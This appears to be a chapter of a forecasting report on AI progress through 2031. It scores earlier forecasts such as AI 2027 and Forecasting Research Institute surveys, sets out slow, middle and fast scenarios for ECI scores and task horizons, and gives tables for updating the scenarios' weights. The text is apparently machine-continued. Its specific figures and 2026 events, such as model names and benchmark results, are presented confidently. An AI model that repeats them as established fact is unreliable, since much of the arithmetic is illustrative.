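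Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute didn't expect a model to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard until the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 did so around the time the survey closed. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this score meant solving five problems out of 15. With so few problems, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The direction of the miss is more informative than its size, because the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

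Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends, and the fast one continued. He also treated scores as if they rose in a straight line, but on an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Epoch AI's September 2025 extrapolations mostly can't be scored yet, because their deadline is 2030. Epoch AI expected that by then AI would implement complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians formalize proof sketches and answer open-ended questions about biology protocols. Judging by the machine-checkable proofs of 2026, AI met the mathematics forecast about four years early. That isn't strictly an error, since Epoch AI predicted only that it would happen by 2030, but a forecast with that much slack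 is of little use for five-year planning.

### How AI 2027 has kept pace

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario that describes AI progress from 2025 until machines surpass people at everything in late 2027. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the group wanted it to be as plausible as something so detailed could be. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely, so marking it true or false would be unfair. The group instead measures how fast events have moved through the story. If $p$ is the pace and $s$ the scenario's date for an event, the event should happen at

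$$2025.25 + \frac{s - 2025.25}{p}$$

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. That figure averages over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but almost half of those predictions were about compute. The top score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

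*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the AI Futures Project's estimate to 70–90% in August 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, settled on 75%. At that pace, an event the scenario placed at the start of 2027 would happen in mid-2027, compared with early 2028 at 60%. Some of the rise may come from the group no longer counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slow.

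The task-length forecast can look right or wrong depending on what it is compared with. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model behind the scenario, and 0.66 times the pace in an erroneous chart the group had published. But Naam calculates that the scenario overstates task lengths in real research work more than 100-fold.

### Forecasts about use

*AI 2027* was mostly right about how people would use agents in 2025. It predicted that companies would advertise assistants that could order a burrito or add up a budget, that these assistants would struggle to find users, and that specialized coding agents would take hold out of public view. It also predicted that workers would give agents instructions through Slack or Teams. AI Futures Project found that agents had become more autonomous, as predicted, but that few people used them through those channels.

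Two older forecasts reach further. In his 2023 essay on "GPT-2030", the researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected a 2030 model to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, to work about five times as fast as a person, and to run in enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work. Progress in mathematics and hacking is ahead of that schedule. The number of copies is at least roughly right, given the previous chapter's median estimate of 7.4 million digital workers for OpenAI.

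Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted in 2024 that something like a "drop-in remote worker" would exist by 2027. It would join a company like a new employee, use its software and messages, and spend weeks finishing a project on its own. The deadline hasn't passed, but it looks too early. Agents can do long, self-contained software jobs, but on OpenAI's own research tasks they are 80% reliable only when the task length is about 16 minutes. Aschenbrenner also expected adoption to jump, because companies wouldn't have to reorganize to use such a worker. So far, people have given agents longer work only gradually.

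Cotra's predictions for 2026 show a similar split. In January she chose five easier tasks that she gave AI an 80% chance of doing by December, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. She checked them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. She found no clear case of an agent organizing a child's birthday party, and organizing a 100-guest wedding was far off. Across the categories, milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

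### Few questions and a skewed sample

Most questions about AI in 2030 are still open, and the ones that close early are a biased sample. A question about whether a model will reach some score by 2030 can resolve "yes" in 2026, but it can't resolve "no" until the deadline. So the forecasts scored so far include too many that underestimated progress. They also include too many about tasks with clear results, because those are the easiest to write questions about, and Cotra notes that such tasks are easier for AI too.

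The forecasters were also unusual. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and a newsletter, and half expected that by 2030 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those respondents forecast 2025 about as accurately as the ones with later dates, so accuracy on one year of benchmarks is little evidence of who is right about when machines will outperform workers at every task. Credentials have not helped much so far either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no overall difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters on 38 questions that 169 people had answered in 2022.

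Individuals who made bold predictions often erred in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* judges mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that a model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but none did. An OpenAI model seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not confirmed it. Todd suggests that when an AI executive promises something in six months, readers should expect it in six to 18 months.

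Forecasts of when general AI will arrive can't yet be checked against outcomes, but we can track how they change. In 2025, forecasts on the platform Metaculus shifted to later dates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their dates later that year, then earlier in 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Such a large change in so short a time makes the median a weak basis for a 2031 forecast.

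This record supports extending a recent benchmark trend for about a year, and trusting forecasts of spending more than estimates of how spending converts into capability. It also supports allowing for faster progress on tests, and slower changes in how AI is used, than a careful forecaster expects.

### From the budget to December 2031

With spending growing 70% a year, the investment-only forecast is that the leaders' compute will quadruple each year, the top ECI score will rise 14 points a year, and the 50% time horizon will double every seven months. Each row of the table below corrects the one before it.

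| Step | Top ECI score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Investment only | 240 | 12,000 hours |
| Spending growth fades and the leaders run out of headroom | 224 | 3,500 hours |
| Fewer experiments slow algorithmic progress | 217 | 2,000 hours |
| AI-run research makes methods improve a quarter faster | 225 | 3,500 hours |
| The best released model is a month behind because of pauses | 224 | 3,200 hours |

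In the second row, algorithms keep improving at their old pace even though compute grows more slowly. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute, the score would be about 211. The third row shows the midpoint between 211 and 224.

At that point, methods add about six of the roughly ten points gained each year. If methods improve 25% faster for five years, they add about eight more points in total. That 25% is slightly below the average speed-up implied by the previous estimates for AI-run research, because the unlikely case of full automation raises that average.

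The ECI column starts from the fast pace since 2024, while the time-horizon column starts from the slower trend since 2019, a doubling every seven months. Starting from a four-month doubling time instead would put the bottom row of the time-horizon column above 200,000 hours. Recent evidence favors the faster trend. From 12 hours in February 2026, a seven-month doubling time predicts 24 hours for September and a four-month one predicts 40. According to press reports, September's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks of about a working week. Using seven months therefore risks repeating Todd's mistake. It is still defensible for 2031 because the gains of 2025 came partly from reinforcement learning that started at a very small scale, but 3,200 hours is more likely to be too low than too high.

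### Three cases

The weights in the next table are illustrative. Each case stands for a range of similar outcomes, since any exact combination of inputs is unlikely. The fast case also includes any self-sustaining acceleration, which the arithmetic can't represent.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative weight | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| World AI spending in 2031 | $1 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $14 trillion |
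| Leaders' compute, end of 2031 against end of 2026 | 18 times | 60 times | About 130 times |
| Algorithmic progress | Slows as much as compute | Slows half as much | Keeps its recent pace |
| AI-run research | No extra help | Methods improve a quarter faster | Almost full automation from 2029 |
| Pauses | Six months behind | One month behind | One month behind |
| Task-length trend before corrections | 7 months | 7 months | 4 months |
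| Top ECI score | 196 | 224 | 261 |
| 50% time horizon | 300 hours | 3,200 hours | Hundreds of thousands of hours |
| 80% time horizon on real research work | 3 hours | 30 hours | Over 2,000 hours |
| Likely interaction mode | People direct agents through the day; unattended week-long jobs are just arriving in well-tested software | Unattended week-long jobs are ordinary in software; elsewhere people delegate shorter jobs and check the results | A few people set goals for many agents; access rights and liability decide what the agents may do alone |

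The row for real research work starts from Naam's figure of 16 minutes at OpenAI and grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon in each case. Naam's figure has barely risen so far, so even three hours isn't certain.

Changing one input at a time in the middle case shows which matters most. Flat spending lowers the ECI score from 224 to about 215, and spending growth of 70% a year raises it to about 229. AI-run research has a much larger effect, moving the score from 216 without extra help to 248 with almost full automation from 2029. Two years of binding limits would lower the score to about 203. For the time horizon, the choice between the seven-month and four-month trends matters most, changing the result about 65-fold, while flat spending divides it by less than three. So a forecaster will gain more from another week studying research automation than from one studying company budgets.

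The same inputs give a 21% chance of an ECI score of at least 240, using the earlier probabilities for AI-run research and pauses and a standard deviation of 15 points for everything else. Setting aside a further 10% for self-sustaining acceleration raises the chance to 29%.

| Threshold at the end of 2031 | Without self-sustaining acceleration | With 10% set aside for it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 91% |
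| 220 | 58% | 62% |
| 240 | 21% | 29% |
| 260 | 4% | 14% |

The right-hand column is the better forecast because it has a thicker upper tail, and progress has repeatedly exceeded researchers' expectations. For example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two consecutive generations of coding models that beat expectations.

### Published views and their definitions

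The AI Futures Project is well above the middle case. Its forecasts depend on how much AI speeds up work inside the companies, which it calls uplift. In August, AI Futures Project described a simple version for the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If $U$ is today's speed-up, $U^*$ the speed-up at that point, and $d$ the doubling time of $U-1$, the wait is

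$$d \times \log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}$$

Kokotajlo's values were $U = 2$, $U^* = 20$ and $d = 5$ months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. Changing $U$ to 4, the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, moves the date to September 2027. Changing $U$ to 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in a study it considers biased downward, moves the date to May 2029. These two dates are about 20 months apart, and nobody has measured $U$ well.

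Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their view after METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they infer that AI alone now speeds up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even under their most aggressive model. Unless developers deliberately slow down, everyone in the group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

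They estimate 2027 or 2028 using several methods. Extending the recent pace of improvement in research judgment gives July or September 2027, extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods draw on the same few months at one company. METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. According to Infobae, the staff's estimates reached 12-fold in October, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the review. A model that three months ago gave the present situation less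 than a 4% chance may also need correcting before anyone filters its runs. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. The 25% weight on the fast case is lower than that, and a reader who trusts the METR estimate more would have reason to raise it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect much slower progress, partly because they answered a harder question. They were asked about AGI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree such a system exists before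 2100. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens before 2039. These forecasts are compatible with the middle case, in which agents in 2031 handle about 30 hours of real research work with 80% reliability.

The same experts' forecast looks too slow on a narrower question. They expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and superforecasters said 2028. METR's figure was 3.1 hours in May 2026. It would reach eight hours in early 2027 if it kept doubling every seven months, as the trend suggests, or by the end of 2027 if it doubled every 14 months.

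The panel was cautious about infrastructure too. In late 2025, its experts' median forecast was 92 GW of hyperscale data center capacity at the end of 2030, up from 36 GW in 2024. By the earlier power estimates, AI chips alone would need about 80 GW at the end of 2031 even if spending stayed flat, so the panel's expectations fit the slow case.

Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 on because he thinks the cheap gains from reinforcement learning are running out, so he could be right even if budgets are generous. The slow case has a similar outcome, but because spending stays flat. The *International AI Safety Report* allows for a plateau, steady progress or dramatic acceleration by 2030. All three cases fall inside that range, but the report gives no probabilities, so its forecast can't be scored.

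Some skeptical forecasts are also too vague to score clearly. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and that nothing particularly scary will have happened. METR's report and July's attack on Hugging Face might already count against both predictions, depending on what their wording means.

### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

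A new observation should move weight toward the cases that made it likely. Each case's new weight is its old weight times the probability of the observation in that case, divided by the sum of the three products. For example, the slow, middle and fast cases start with weights of 20%, 55% and 25%. If OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks is still under 30 minutes at the end of 2027, and that had a probability of 55%, 25% and 5% in the three cases, the products are 0.11, 0.1375 and 0.0125, which sum to 0.26. The new weights are then 42%, 53% and 5%.

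The other rows use similar judgments about how likely each observation is. Every row starts from the original weights.

| By when | Observation | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | The four largest spenders plan less than $850 billion for 2027 | 54% | 37% | 9% |
| End of 2027 | Chipmakers have started no new leading-edge factories beyond those announced in 2026 | 30% | 55% | 15% |
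| End of 2027 | OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks is under 30 minutes | 42% | 53% | 5% |
| End of 2027 | That horizon is two hours or more | 3% | 36% | 61% |
| End of 2027 | No company has a superhuman AI researcher | 22% | 59% | 19% |
| End of 2028 | The top ECI score is 185 or lower | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| End of 2028 | The top ECI score is 205 or higher | 2% | 21% | 77% |

If there is no superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2027, these weights should change little, because full automation mostly comes later in the fast case. That outcome should count much more against the AI Futures Project's forecast. Someone who gave a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 would have a squared error of 0.36 if it doesn't arrive and 0.16 if it does. If it does arrive, these weights would be obsolete, since people still do most of the research in both the slow and middle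 cases.

The ECI thresholds use the scale from before the November revision. The OpenAI figures should include Naam's upward adjustment, or the company's reported horizon will look shorter for reasons unrelated to the models.

A pause should lower the forecast directly, by about a point for each month of delay likely to remain at the deadline. Legislation that let a regulator limit training would justify raising the 5% chance of binding rules. Such rules would lower the forecast far more than a voluntary stop.

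Two new sources could improve these updates. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of its pace of progress. If that analysis puts the speed-up near 1.3, at the bottom of METR's range, a quarter of the fast case's weight should move to the middle case. Zvi reports that OpenAI has begun to publish how well its base models predict text over time. Regular releases of this data would show whether gains from training on text are slowing, which outsiders have so far had to guess from benchmark scores.

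Several of these observations tend to occur together. If the big companies cut their spending plans, chipmakers will probably also delay factories, so applying both rows in full would count much of the same news twice. It's safer to apply only the row that moves the weights most, and add another only when it concerns a different input, such as research automation.
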